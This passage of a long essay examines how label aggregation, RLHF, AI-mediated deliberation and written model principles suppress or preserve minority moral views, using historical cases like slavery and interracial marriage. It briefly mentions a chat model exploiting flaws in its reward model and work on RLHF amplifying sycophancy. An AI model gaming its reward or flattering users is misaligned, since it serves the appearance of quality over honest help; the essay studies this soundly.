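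The rule fails for farmed animals. Applied literally, it would seat farmers, slaughterhouse workers and people who eat meat, but not the animals. Someone could sit on the animals' behalf, but the developer would have to pick that person, and the choice between, say, a vet employed by the industry and a vegan campaigner would largely settle the verdict.

### When jurors can talk

Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out deliberation, which is much of what a court jury does. This omission would matter little if discussion rarely changed verdicts. The best-known evidence comes from Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's study of American trials in the 1950s, which included interviews with jurors from 225 trials. In more than 90% of those trials, the jury reached the verdict favored by the majority on the first ballot. Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001) reviewed 206 jury studies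 in *Jury Decision Making* and called this one of the field's most widely replicated findings. However, 136 of those studies used mock juries, whose verdicts had no consequences.

The first ballot is a poor measure of what jurors thought before they talked. *The Hung Jury*, by Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, drew on a survey of jurors, judges and lawyers in 382 serious criminal trials in Los Angeles, Maricopa County (Phoenix), the Bronx and Washington. Only about two in ten jurors said their jury had voted right at the start. Four in ten said the first vote came in the middle of the discussion or later, by which time some jurors had probably changed their minds.

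Jurors in the minority on the first vote also sometimes won. In 89 of the trials, a strong majority first voted to convict, and 11 of those juries (12%) acquitted. In 71 trials, a strong majority first voted to acquit, and 3 of those juries (4%) convicted. A program that only counted first votes would have reached the opposite verdict in these 14 cases. Abramson (2007) notes in *Anger at Angry Jurors* that the study does not define a "strong majority", so these cases may not include one in which a lone juror persuaded the other eleven, as in the film *12 Angry Men*.

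Most of this evidence concerns facts rather than morals. Kalven and Zeisel attributed 71% of hung juries, those that could not agree on a verdict, to problems with the evidence, and only 17% to jurors' feelings about the law. A later study, summarised by the Office of Justice Programs, also lists concern about the fairness of the law among the main reasons. In the 1850s, some Northern juries refused to convict people who had helped fugitive slaves, but a century later some Southern juries refused to convict white men who had killed Black people.

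### What a lone juror needs

A juror in a small minority has the most influence when the verdict must be unanimous. As Abramson puts it, eleven people who can outvote the twelfth don't need to persuade him. Hans and colleagues report that juries assess the evidence less thoroughly when a majority is enough. Unanimity would give rare moral views far more influence than majority voting does, as the table shows for random juries of twelve.

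| Share holding the view | Wins at least seven seats | Has at least one seat | Has at least two seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (interracial marriage, US, 1958) | almost 0 | 38.7% | 8.1% |
| 20% (interracial marriage, US, 1968) | 0.4% | 93.1% | 72.5% |
| 27% (votes for women, House of Commons, 1867) | 2.2% | 97.7% | 87.5% |
| 40% (same-sex relations, US, 2001) | 15.8% | 99.8% | 98.0% |

The last column matters because people seldom hold out alone. Kalven and Zeisel found that juries rarely hung unless several jurors had disagreed at the start. When only one or two jurors held out to the end, they seemed to need "companionship at the beginning of the deliberations". The later study fits this pattern. Of the 42 hung juries with a known final vote, 19 ended with one or two jurors in the minority, but only two of the hung juries with a known first vote had begun with a strong majority. In 1958,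 a supporter of interracial marriage on a randomly chosen jury would have been the only supporter on it about 64% of the time. Such a juror would often have given in, even under a rule that let one person block the verdict.

Requiring unanimity also protects careless and eccentric dissent. Abramson discusses a magazine article about four trials in Washington that each ended with a single juror refusing to convict. One clipped discount coupons while the others talked, and another put on headphones. Four anecdotes do not show how common this is, and Abramson says reliable data are still lacking. These jurors resemble annotators who click at random, but a jury that has to listen to a dissenter can at least find out whether she has reasons.

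### The burden of proof

Minorities in the 382 trials succeeded in 11 of 89 cases when they argued for acquittal and in 3 of 71 when they argued for conviction. That difference is small enough to be chance, but experiments with mock juries also found an advantage for acquittal. According to a review that Hans and colleagues cite, a two-thirds majority for conviction led to a guilty verdict 67% of the time, while a two-thirds majority for acquittal led to a not guilty verdict 94% of the time. Real juries show this pattern less consistently. In one study, 71% of 24 evenly split juries went on to convict.

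The most likely explanation for the asymmetry is the burden of proof. A criminal court may convict only if guilt is proved beyond reasonable doubt, so a juror who favours acquittal needs to raise just one doubt that the others can't dismiss, while a juror who favours conviction has to remove every such doubt. Abramson points out that no juror in *12 Angry Men* concludes that the defendant is innocent.

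A developer could build a similar asymmetry into labels, for example by labeling an action as wrong only if at least ten of twelve jurors condemn it. Under this rule, about 1% of random juries would have declined to condemn interracial marriage in 1958, and 44% in 1968. By comparison, 0.4% of juries in 1968 would have approved of it by a majority.

A rule against hasty condemnation would also have protected slave owners. The burden of justification has to fall on whoever harms or coerces someone else, which would have meant the slave owner in 1688 and the surgeon in 1937. The Germantown petitioners put it there when they asked what justified slaveholding. Farmed animals would benefit too, since people can require a farmer to justify what he does even though the animals can't vote.

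Such a rule settles less than it seems to, because people disagree about what counts as harm. Basil of Caesarea thought slavery benefited slaves. In the debate over prohibition, drinkers could say the burden lay on those who wanted to ban alcohol, while drunkards' families could say it lay on those who wanted to keep selling it.

### Weighing reasons instead of votes

Jurors who talk can judge each other's reasons as well as count each other's votes. Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, tried to automate this. They used posts from the Reddit forum behind *Scruples*, where commenters say who was at fault in a quarrel. They chose 600 posts on which the comments were sharply divided. The method has three steps:

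1. The language model GPT-5.1 reads each comment and records whether the commenter thinks the poster caused harm, meant to, showed empathy and apologised. It also scores the comment from 1 to 5 on each of five qualities: justification, deliberation, ethical principle, fairness and freedom from bias.
2. Claims about harm and intent get the weight (justification + deliberation) × freedom from bias. Claims about empathy and apology get the weight (principle + fairness) × freedom from bias. For each of the four questions, a program called a solver accepts the answer that contradicts the least total weight.
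3. Fixed rules turn the four answers into a verdict. A poster who did no harm is not at fault, and one who did harm on purpose is. If the harm was accidental, the verdict depends on whether the poster showed empathy or apologised.

The second step is in practice a weighted vote on each question, because nothing in the solver links one question to another, though Munir and colleagues present it as a search for logical consistency. A comment's weight can range from 2 to 50, so the best comment counts 25 times as much as the worst. In the paper's example, an expert with a weight of 50 outvotes ten trolls with a weight of 5 each, but those weights produce a tie.

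The method changed 372 of the 600 verdicts (62%), mostly from clearing the poster to blaming them. These changes don't necessarily show that the method disagreed with the majority, because Reddit's official verdict is the one in the most upvoted comment, which may not be what most commenters thought. Three reviewers who did not know either verdict agreed with the method on 86% of a sample of 50 posts. The researchers treat this as a check on consistency, not as proof that the verdicts are right.

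Under these weights, good reasons could have helped some past minority views win. A 20% view would win if its supporters' comments had more than four times the average weight of their opponents'. If supporters scored 4 on every quality and opponents scored 2, their weights would be 32 and 8 and the two sides would tie, so supporters would need only a slightly higher score to win. A 27% view would need a ratio of only 2.7. Mill's side might have reached that in 1867, since he gave detailed arguments and Laing admitted that people who shared his own instinct might have no arguments for it. But a 4% view would need a ratio of 24, so almost every supporter would have to get the highest possible weight and almost every opponent the lowest.

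Supporters of eugenics would also have scored well, because they published long justifications that looked careful. A scorer who shared the opinions of a slave society might have marked an abolitionist down for bias. The method includes no question about consent or power, which the researchers acknowledge. A commenter who thought a slave was well fed and content would record no harm, and the rules would clear the slave's owner.

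### The Habermas Machine

A different approach lets people respond to one another through an AI mediator. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) presents one named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. About five people each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many statements that the group might accept, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The program combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the group the leading drafts. The members vote on these and criticise the winner in writing, and the program then writes revised versions for a second vote.

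The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In 75 groups that compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, participants preferred the machine's 56% of the time. In three other sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. Opinions within groups also moved closer together, which did not happen when people only read each other's views.

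*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers. The statements revised after the critiques gave the minority more than its proportional share. Yet support for the majority's position grew during the discussion. Outside judges saw no clear difference between the machine and the human mediators in whether their statements included the minority's view.

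A developer could strengthen the minority's position by changing how the simulated election counts votes. An earlier version of the machine could choose the statement that would leave its least satisfied participant as satisfied as possible. This rule would have helped the one supporter of interracial marriage in a group of five in 1958, but it would have helped a lone opponent in 2021 just as much.

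The more serious difficulty is that common ground on slavery could have left out the petitioners' claim that nobody may own a person. A group of Quakers in 1688 could probably have agreed that masters should not beat slaves or separate families, and even the petitioners might have accepted that as an improvement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related criticism by the scholar Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation and that Habermas himself did not make consensus the goal of deliberation.

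*Habermolt* (2026) describes the alternative of publishing several statements that represent the group's opinions in proportion. The Germantown petitioners could then have had their own statement. But if each statement represented an equal share of the participants, a view held by 4% of them would get one only in a set of about 25.

The researchers also warn that statements written for large groups could become short and bland, and they tested the machine only on small ones. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. An objection to slavery would have to pass through three levels, as the Germantown petition did, and survive a compromise at each. People at the later levels might never read the original argument, though publishing every table's statement would at least let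 them find it.

### When the jurors are language models

Having AI models do the debating would be much cheaper. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave five models, including versions of Grok, Llama and GPT-4.1, 1,000 dilemmas in which a driverless car with failed brakes must hit one group or another. The models voted privately, then read one another's reasons and debated for up to five rounds. They were unanimous on 364 dilemmas before the debate and 947 after it.

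The models reached agreement mainly because those in the minority changed their votes. A model's odds of changing its vote were almost 27 times as high if it had started in the minority, after controlling for the model, the type of dilemma and the length of its arguments. As a result, the group moved away from the preferences of the millions of people who had answered such dilemmas online. The average gap between the models' preferences and people's rose from 0.209 to 0.315, where 0 is a perfect match. Qwen, the model closest to human opinion at first, changed its vote most often, and its gap nearly tripled.

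Todorov and colleagues emphasise that a larger gap does not prove the models' judgments became morally worse, because the human average is not a moral standard. Their models were also fairly small or inexpensive, and stronger models might hold their positions better. But a debate that almost always ends in agreement is a poor way to find out which disagreements are worth keeping.

The change was greatest when the choice was between people and animals. On a measure where 0 means no preference and 1 means always saving the people, the models' average rose from about 0.6, close to the human figure, to more than 0.95. Before the debate, some of their votes had favoured the animals. A developer who kept only the final verdicts would have seen almost no sign of those votes, although saving the private first votes would have taken very little effort.

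## Averaging preferences when chat models are trained

Training can nearly eliminate a minority view from a chat model's replies even when nobody takes a majority vote or discards dissenting judgments. Developers commonly show annotators two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and include every choice in the training data. If annotators split 80–20, the trained model can give the answer that 20% preferred only about once in a million replies.

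### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, divide it into three steps:

1. Developers train a language model on examples of good answers. The result is the starting model.
2. The starting model produces pairs of answers, and annotators pick the better one in each pair. Developers then train a reward model, which gives every answer a score, to match these choices.
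3. Developers train the chat model to produce answers with high scores, but subtract a penalty when it moves away from the starting model. Without the penalty, it could learn to exploit flaws in the reward model.

Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the share of annotators who prefer A is *e*ᵃ/(*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ). The odds in favour of A are therefore *e*ᵃ⁻ᵇ. If 80% prefer A, the odds are 4 to 1 and the gap between the scores is ln 4, or about 1.39. At this stage, the gap preserves the split as exactly as a soft label would.

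The loss can come in the third step. Training looks for the probabilities π that maximise

average score − β × average of ln(π/π₀),

where π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to the same answer. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and β sets how much it costs. The best solution makes π proportional to π₀ times *e* to the power (score/β). From even starting odds, the trained model's odds for A are then 4 to the power 1/β. That is 4 to 1 at β = 1, but about a million to 1 at β = 0.1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the same result and extends it to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that needs no separate reward model.

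The table shows the formula's results for past opinion, assuming that the starting odds are even and that everyone outside the minority prefers the opposite answer. The β values are illustrative, since suitable settings vary between projects.

| Share holding the view | Chance of the minority's answer at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (interracial marriage, US, 1958) | 4% | 0.2% | almost 0 |
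| 20% (interracial marriage, US, 1968) | 20% | 5.9% | one in a million |
| 27% (votes for women, House of Commons, 1867) | 27% | 12.0% | one in 21,000 |
| 40% (same-sex relations, US, 2001) | 40% | 30.8% | 1.7% |

At β = 0.1, a 40% view does about as badly as it would in a majority vote by 101 people. A better reward model would not help, because the one in this example is already perfect. Xiao and colleagues stress the same point.

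The starting model also affects the result, because the penalty meant to keep the model sensible ties it to its starting odds. If it learned from text in which four writers in five disapproved of interracial marriage, those odds were already 4 to 1 in favor of disapproval. Even at β = 1, training on annotators' preferences multiplies them by another 4, to 16 to 1, so the 20% view appears in one reply in seventeen. Majority opinion therefore counts twice, once through the text and once through the annotators.

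Developers can also use the reward model to choose among a model's answers without changing the model itself. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats this method, best-of-*N*, as another way to shift a model towards high-scoring answers. Suppose a model is equally likely to give the majority's answer or the minority's, and a program keeps the highest-scoring of 16 attempts. The user sees the minority's answer only when all 16 attempts give it, which happens once in 65,536 replies. This holds whether the majority is 80% or 51%, since the majority's answer needs only a slightly higher score to be chosen.

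Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that language models often gave more than 99% probability to the dominant opinion on a question. The formula predicts this for a small β, though the finding does not isolate the cause. Their remedy replaces the penalty with one that rewards variety, so that an 80–20 split stays 80–20. In tests on two small models, it reduced the distance between the model's probabilities and those implied by the reward model by 29% and 41%. The remaining distance was substantial, and even complete success would only return the model to the proportions of the annotator pool.

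### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

When a question has more than two possible answers, as most do, the reward model ranks them by Borda count rather than simply following the majority. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to each of the other answers. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

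Suppose a user asks how to cook a lobster, and the model can say to boil it alive, say to stun it first, or give a useless reply. Sixty per cent of annotators find stunning fussy and rank the answers in that order. The other 40% object to boiling the animal alive, so they rank stunning first, the useless reply second and live boiling last. Live boiling wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other answers, so its Borda count, which here is its average win rate against them, is 0.6. Stunning wins 40% of its comparisons with live boiling and all of those with the useless reply, so its Borda count is 0.7. The reward model therefore scores the minority's preferred answer highest, although most annotators prefer live boiling.

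The minority wins here because the majority finds the minority's answer tolerable. The minority view needs more than a third of the annotators to win. If there were 24 useless replies instead of one, and each group ranked them all where it ranked the original, slightly less than 4% would be enough. The choice of which answers to compare can therefore decide a moral question, and the people making that choice may not know it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) notes that developers end up with a Borda-like rule even when they mean to stay neutral.

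The same rule harms a minority whose view the majority ranks last. Like the search for common ground, the rule would probably have favoured a Quaker statement against beating slaves over the petitioners' claim that nobody may own a person.

It also ignores how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a chatbot to advise on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poor students. Poor students need the information badly, but each comparison counts the same, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Similarly, a slave's choice between two answers about slavery would have counted no more than a mildly interested bystander's. The researchers also prove that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many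 it has. They acknowledge that weighing strength of feeling is risky too, because fanatics also feel strongly.

Sometimes no set of scores fits the comparisons. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give a case in which two thirds of annotators prefer the first answer to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. Each preference requires a score gap of ln 2, but the three gaps in the cycle must add up to zero. The closest fit gives all three answers the same score, so a three-way moral dispute looks like indifference. They also cite a proof that reward models do match pairwise majorities if a single person labels each comparison, so the Borda result depends on how developers collect the data.

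Forcing people to choose one answer also hides their agreement that others are acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians mark each of three answers to a question as acceptable or not, with three people judging each question. On 79% of 107 questions, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority, and a method that keeps only one would have discarded the others. But participants accepted 65% of all answers, and at that rate about 80% of questions would have had two or more such answers by chance. The study shows that people often accept several answers, though it is weaker evidence that the discarded ones reflect distinct moral outlooks.

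### Averaging moral weights

Researchers have also averaged moral preferences directly. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, people judge dilemmas about driverless cars. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu et al., 2017) used about 18 million of these decisions by 1.3 million people to estimate how much weight each person gave to features of a dilemma, such as the number of pedestrians. It then averaged the weights into a single set for the car to use.

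Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyzed how this averaging affects a minority. They assumed two groups, each with identical members, and represented each group's weights as an arrow. The angle between the arrows measures how often the groups disagree, which is on half of all dilemmas at 90° and five sixths at 150°. The share of these disputes that the minority wins is the angle between the average arrow and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows.

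When the arrow for a 20% minority points 90° away from the majority's, the average arrow lies 14° from the majority's, so the minority wins 14/90, or 15.6%, of disputed cases. At 150° it wins only 6%. Both figures are below its 20% share, and the shortfall grows as the groups move further apart. Majority vote would be even worse for this minority, which would win no disputed cases if everyone voted.

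The result changes if people exaggerate to pull the average their way. Feffer and colleagues looked for equilibria, in which neither group could gain by changing its report. In every equilibrium, the majority wins every dispute. With a 20% minority, the majority can do this by tilting its reported weights about 14.5° away from the minority's, which cancels whatever the minority reports. If the groups are more than about 165° apart, no equilibrium exists.

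People can exaggerate this precisely only if they know roughly what everyone else wants and how large each group is. Paid annotators who compare chatbot answers seldom know either, so the findings about honest reports are the better guide to ordinary training. An organised campaign would be closer to the strategic case.

### Random choice, protected groups and personal models

Feffer and colleagues discuss a remedy called random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen person's preferences determine the outcome. Like choosing answers in proportion to the votes, it gives a minority its share on average but leaves important decisions to chance. It has the added advantage that nobody gains by lying about their preferences.

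Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that a single model can reproduce such a lottery on average by varying its answers. Under their assumptions, a model fitted to pooled comparisons behaves as if each answer came from a randomly chosen annotator. This corresponds to β = 1 with even starting odds, so their result is consistent with the collapse at lower values. They also prove that a random dictatorship can do arbitrarily badly when a few people care enormously about something that nearly everyone else mildly opposes. They did not find this pattern in data on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and driverless cars. Slavery in Syracuse may have come close to this pattern, if many free people cared little either way.

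A second remedy gives priority to the group that a model serves worst. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) compares two versions of this objective on film reviews, a task quite different from moral disagreement, with minorities of different sizes. In a simple moral dispute, suppose each of two groups gains one point when the model gives the answer that group prefers and loses one when it gives the other. The worst-off group does best if the model gives each answer half the time, whatever the size of the groups. In 1958, supporters of interracial marriage would have made up 4% of the pool, but the model would have given their answer half the time. It would have done the same for people who still did not approve of interracial marriage in 2021 and for the prohibitionists of 1892.

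Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a more moderate version, which maximises average welfare while keeping everyone above a chosen floor. It gives extra weight only to people who would otherwise fall below that floor. They tested it with the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Standard RLHF left some of these people worse off than a model that chose at random. Setting a floor prevented this, but raising the floor lowered average welfare.

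The floor protects anyone dissatisfied with a model's answers, including bigots. It would distinguish slaves from slave owners only if developers measured what happens to people instead of how much they like an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy has a similar limit. Their reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer, so developers can avoid answers whose range includes very low scores. This reduced how often one model preferred harmful answers to trick questions from 25% to 13%. In principle, it would also let a 4% minority block an answer it detests, whatever its reasons.

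A third approach is to give different users different answers. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on averaged preferences serves a typical user who does not exist. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want caveats, a personalized model can give each person what they prefer. This works well for tone and length. On slavery, however, it would have given an abolitionist answers that condemned the practice and given his pro-slavery neighbour answers that approved of buying captives.

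Gârbacea anticipates the problem and would not personalise answers that could harm other people. But most of the historical cases involved harm to others, and people disagreed about whether the harm existed or mattered. On such questions, somebody would still have to choose one answer for everyone, perhaps by averaging. She also warns that a personalised model may make people so comfortable with their present values that they never reconsider them.

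*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and using a suitable method for each. A developer could average preferences about style but handle moral objections differently. The proposal does not settle how to weigh the dimensions when they conflict. A single reward model also has to weigh them, but its weighting is harder to see.

### Collecting the labels again

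A defender of averaging can reply that none of this has to be permanent, much as Williams does about moral mistakes in general. Developers replace their models often and can ask new annotators each time, so the labels will change as opinion changes.

The American polls on interracial marriage show how well this could work. When approval rose from 48% to 64% in 1997, a retrained model's chance of giving the approving answer would have jumped from 31% to 99.7%, using the formula above with β = 0.1. The opposing view would then have been nearly erased, as the approving view would have been in 1958. People would have received the disapproving answer for decades before retraining replaced it.

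This defence assumes that people keep forming their opinions independently of the models. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that they may not. A model learns what people believe and repeats it to them. They take the answer as independent confirmation and become more confident. The next model learns from their greater confidence, so the same belief is counted as evidence again in each round.

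In their mathematical version, one model and many users all try to estimate an unknown number from their own noisy measurements. The model's trust in each user is λ₁ and each user's trust in the model is λ₂, where 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. Everyone eventually reaches the true value if the number of users times λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, but if the product is above 1, the group is certain to settle on a false value. With 100 users, trust of slightly more than 0.1 in both directions puts the product above 1. Qiu and colleagues add that people place less trust in each member of a large group, so a huge user base doesn't automatically do the same.

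For moral questions, the model is too pessimistic because its users never talk to each other, so they can't argue. It is also too optimistic because it treats each user's own evidence as unbiased, when people with a shared upbringing can agree on a mistake without any feedback loop.

In one simulation, researchers gave 100 copies of a small language model opinions from an online debating forum, on subjects such as whether population decline is good. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy that summarized all their opinions. On all four subjects, the copies' opinions converged near one end of the scale, even when they had started in two opposed camps. But the researchers had told the copies how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so the result shows how lock-in could happen more than how likely it is.

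The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year and measured how varied the users' ideas about morality, politics and religion were. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, variety fell on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary because something else may have changed on those dates. Users may also raise fewer subjects without coming to agree about them.

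Americans in 1958 lived among laws, newspapers and neighbours that mostly opposed interracial marriage, but they later changed their minds. A strong majority evidently does not lock in an opinion if dissenters can still reach people. Lock-in would be a greater danger if most people took their moral questions to a few models that never gave the minority's answer. Collecting new labels would not by itself reveal this, because the labels would show the same stable majority whether people had reconsidered their view or only heard it repeated. A developer could learn more by comparing annotators who use chat models heavily with those who hardly use them, or by running randomised trials, as Qiu and colleagues suggest.

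### Written principles

Besides using pooled comparisons, some developers shape a chat model's moral judgments by writing down how it should behave and training it on the text. In January 2026, Anthropic published a long document of this kind, *Claude's Constitution*, and explained that its models use it to create training examples and rank possible answers. Some of the comparisons used to train a current model therefore come from another model applying written principles rather than from a pool of annotators.

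The document tells the model to treat ethics as an open inquiry and to remain uncertain about which moral theory is right. By default, the model should keep its opinion to itself on questions such as abortion, where informed people disagree because their values differ. Anthropic also says that its understanding of ethics is limited and that it expects to revise the document, so the guidance can change as moral views change.

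Anthropic allows its model to reach unpopular moral conclusions in an argument, but wants it to act within basic norms that most people share. The model should treat a serious conflict with those norms as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. In Syracuse, guidance like this would have let a model argue against slavery but discouraged it from helping a slave escape. In 1900, it would also have discouraged a model from acting on the case for eugenics.

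In the 2025 versions of its equivalent, the *Model Spec*, OpenAI instructs models to describe the significant views fairly on contested questions, but to say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong when a user asks. Annotators cannot overturn that instruction, however many disagree with it. But it protects a view that is already widely accepted, and an American company in 1850 might have treated slavery as a contested question.

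Like prescriptive guidelines for annotators, written principles replace the pool's opinions with those of a few writers. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that pooling preferences requires such choices too, because somebody has to decide whose preferences count and how to combine them. A published text at least lets outsiders read and dispute some of those decisions. But Wojtowicz and colleagues still describe RLHF as the standard approach in 2026. Neither company's document states how much of a model's training comes from written principles and how much from pooled human choices.

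## Whether dissent that will last can be recognised in advance

Most rules for combining labels would have treated an opponent of slavery and a supporter of eugenics alike, because both were in the minority. A developer could do better by giving extra weight only to dissent that later generations will share, if some sign distinguished it at the time. Researchers have looked for such signs in court records, the arguments people give, what people expect others to say, and language models trained on old books.

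### How often dissenters win

Famous cases make dissent seem more likely to succeed than it is, because few people keep track of moral campaigns that failed. To find out how often dissent succeeds, a researcher needs a list of dissents drawn up before anyone knew the outcome.

US Supreme Court judges who disagree with a ruling can publish their reasons, and the dissent stays on record whether or not anyone adopts it. According to Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* (2026), 236 of the Court's 29,202 rulings up to its 2024 term (0.8%) overturned an earlier decision, and some overturned several. Pew's figures on how long the overturned decisions had stood add up to 292 decisions, or about 1% of all rulings. They had stood for 29 years on average, ten of them for a century or more.

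This count is only a rough guide to how often dissents prevail. Many rulings are unanimous, and some of those have been overturned too. The Court may also overturn a ruling for reasons the dissenters never gave. The count includes a ruling only if a majority of the Court said it was overturning it, or used equivalent words. It therefore leaves out the 1927 decision that upheld compulsory sterilisation, which the Court has never formally overturned, although later opinion sided with the only dissenter, Pierce Butler. Butler gave no reasons, so nobody could have recognised the merit of his dissent by reading it.

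Economic cases and criminal procedure account for more than half of the rulings that overturned an earlier one, so most of the disputes were not about morals either. Pew's percentages imply that about 1.1% of rulings in the category that covers civil rights and privacy overturned an earlier one, close to the overall rate. A dissent can also win in court without winning broad acceptance. The view of the two judges who dissented from *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling on abortion, prevailed in 2022, but abortion still divides Americans.

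The best-known dissent that later prevailed is John Marshall Harlan's in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896). Seven judges upheld a Louisiana law that made railways separate black and white passengers, and Harlan alone objected. He wrote that the Constitution is "color-blind", and that everyone knew the law's purpose was to keep black people out of white carriages, whatever the majority said about equal treatment. The Court rejected the "separate but equal" doctrine for schools in 1954.

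A careful reader in 1896 could have seen the strength of Harlan's argument in his Plessy v. Ferguson dissent. He took a principle that the majority claimed to accept and showed that they applied it unequally, as the Germantown petitioners had done with the golden rule. But a developer who concluded that Harlan was a reliable judge of racial questions would have been wrong. In the same dissent, he complained that the law let Chinese people, whom he described as too different for American citizenship, sit with white passengers. In 1883 he had joined a unanimous ruling that let Alabama punish adultery more severely when the couple were of different races.

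Dissents can also influence the law without overturning anything. For *How to Lose Cases and Influence People* (2017), Hinkle and Nelson collected 5,795 dissents written from 1937 to 2014. According to SCOTUSblog's *Academic highlight*, 923 of them (16%) received at least one uncritical citation in a later majority opinion. Dissents with more distinctive words and more negative emotional words were more likely to be cited this way. Positive emotional words made no significant difference, nor did ending with "I dissent" instead of the customary "I respectfully dissent", which the researchers treated as a sign of strong feeling. Smelcer (2015), in *The Evolution of Dissent in the United States Supreme Court*, found that later Courts were more likely to cite and discuss well-crafted dissents.

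Vivid language and skilful writing may help later judges remember a dissent, but they are weak evidence that it is right. Hinkle and Nelson give the example of a 1983 dissent in which Sandra Day O'Connor proposed a looser test for restrictions on abortion. The dissent contained 126 distinctive words, compared with an average of 31. The Court adopted her test in 1992 and discarded it in 2022. A rule that rewarded memorable writing would also have favoured prohibition campaigners, who wrote vividly about drunkards.

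When few dissents prevail, even those that show a good sign of success usually fail. Suppose that 2% of dissents eventually prevail, and that some feature appears in 80% of those and in only 20% of the rest. Among 1,000 dissents, 16 of the 20 that prevail would have the feature, but so would 196 of the 980 that fail. A dissent with the feature would have about a 7.5% chance of prevailing. That is almost four times the original chance, which may justify keeping the dissenting vote and asking more annotators, but it is too low to justify making the dissenter's answer the label.

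### Which side has the more widely accepted arguments

Harlan's case suggests looking at the argument instead of the person. Researchers at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm have built a theory of opinion change on this idea. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, explain that people keep hearing moral arguments, and that arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty matter to both liberals and conservatives, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity matter mainly to conservatives. An opinion supported by the widely accepted arguments can win converts in both groups, so it should slowly gain on its rival. The researchers call this its argument advantage.

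To measure it, they ask people a yes-or-no question, such as whether the law should forbid prayer in public schools. Each person then sees a list of general arguments, such as "someone is denied his or her rights". They tick those that support their own answer and those they would expect from someone who gave the opposite answer. For each person, the advantage of "yes" is

(accepted kinds ticked for "yes")/4 − (accepted kinds ticked for "no")/4,

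where the four accepted kinds are harm, violence, fairness and liberty. Someone who thinks that harm and fairness support "yes" and that liberty supports "no" gives "yes" a score of 2/4 − 1/4, or 0.25. The opinion's argument advantage is the average of these scores.

Liberals and conservatives produced nearly the same scores. Across 27 questions from an American election survey, their scores had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. So people on opposite sides of an issue largely agree about which arguments belong to which side. This makes the method attractive for a back-test, because a developer could in principle have used it without first deciding who was right.

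The researchers first tested the theory on 44 years of American polling. Eriksson and colleagues report that opinions with an argument advantage tended to gain support, and that those with a larger advantage gained it faster. An experiment with 375 Americans supports the proposed mechanism. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, participants took positions on nine issues and then read short arguments. Arguments about care and fairness persuaded both liberals and conservatives, while those about loyalty, authority and tradition influenced only conservatives.

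### Forecasts to 2030

Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, turned the theory into forecasts. If a share *y* of the public holds an opinion, its log odds are ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)). The forecast adds the same amount to the log odds in every period:

change per period = α + β × argument advantage.

The researchers estimate α and β from past trends on many questions. Using log odds keeps the forecast between 0 and 100% and makes rare views slow to reach a majority. If the log odds rise by 0.05 a year, a view needs about 28 years to go from 20% to 50%, but 64 years to get there from 4%. The log odds of approval for interracial marriage rose faster, by an average of 0.09 a year between 1958 and 2021.

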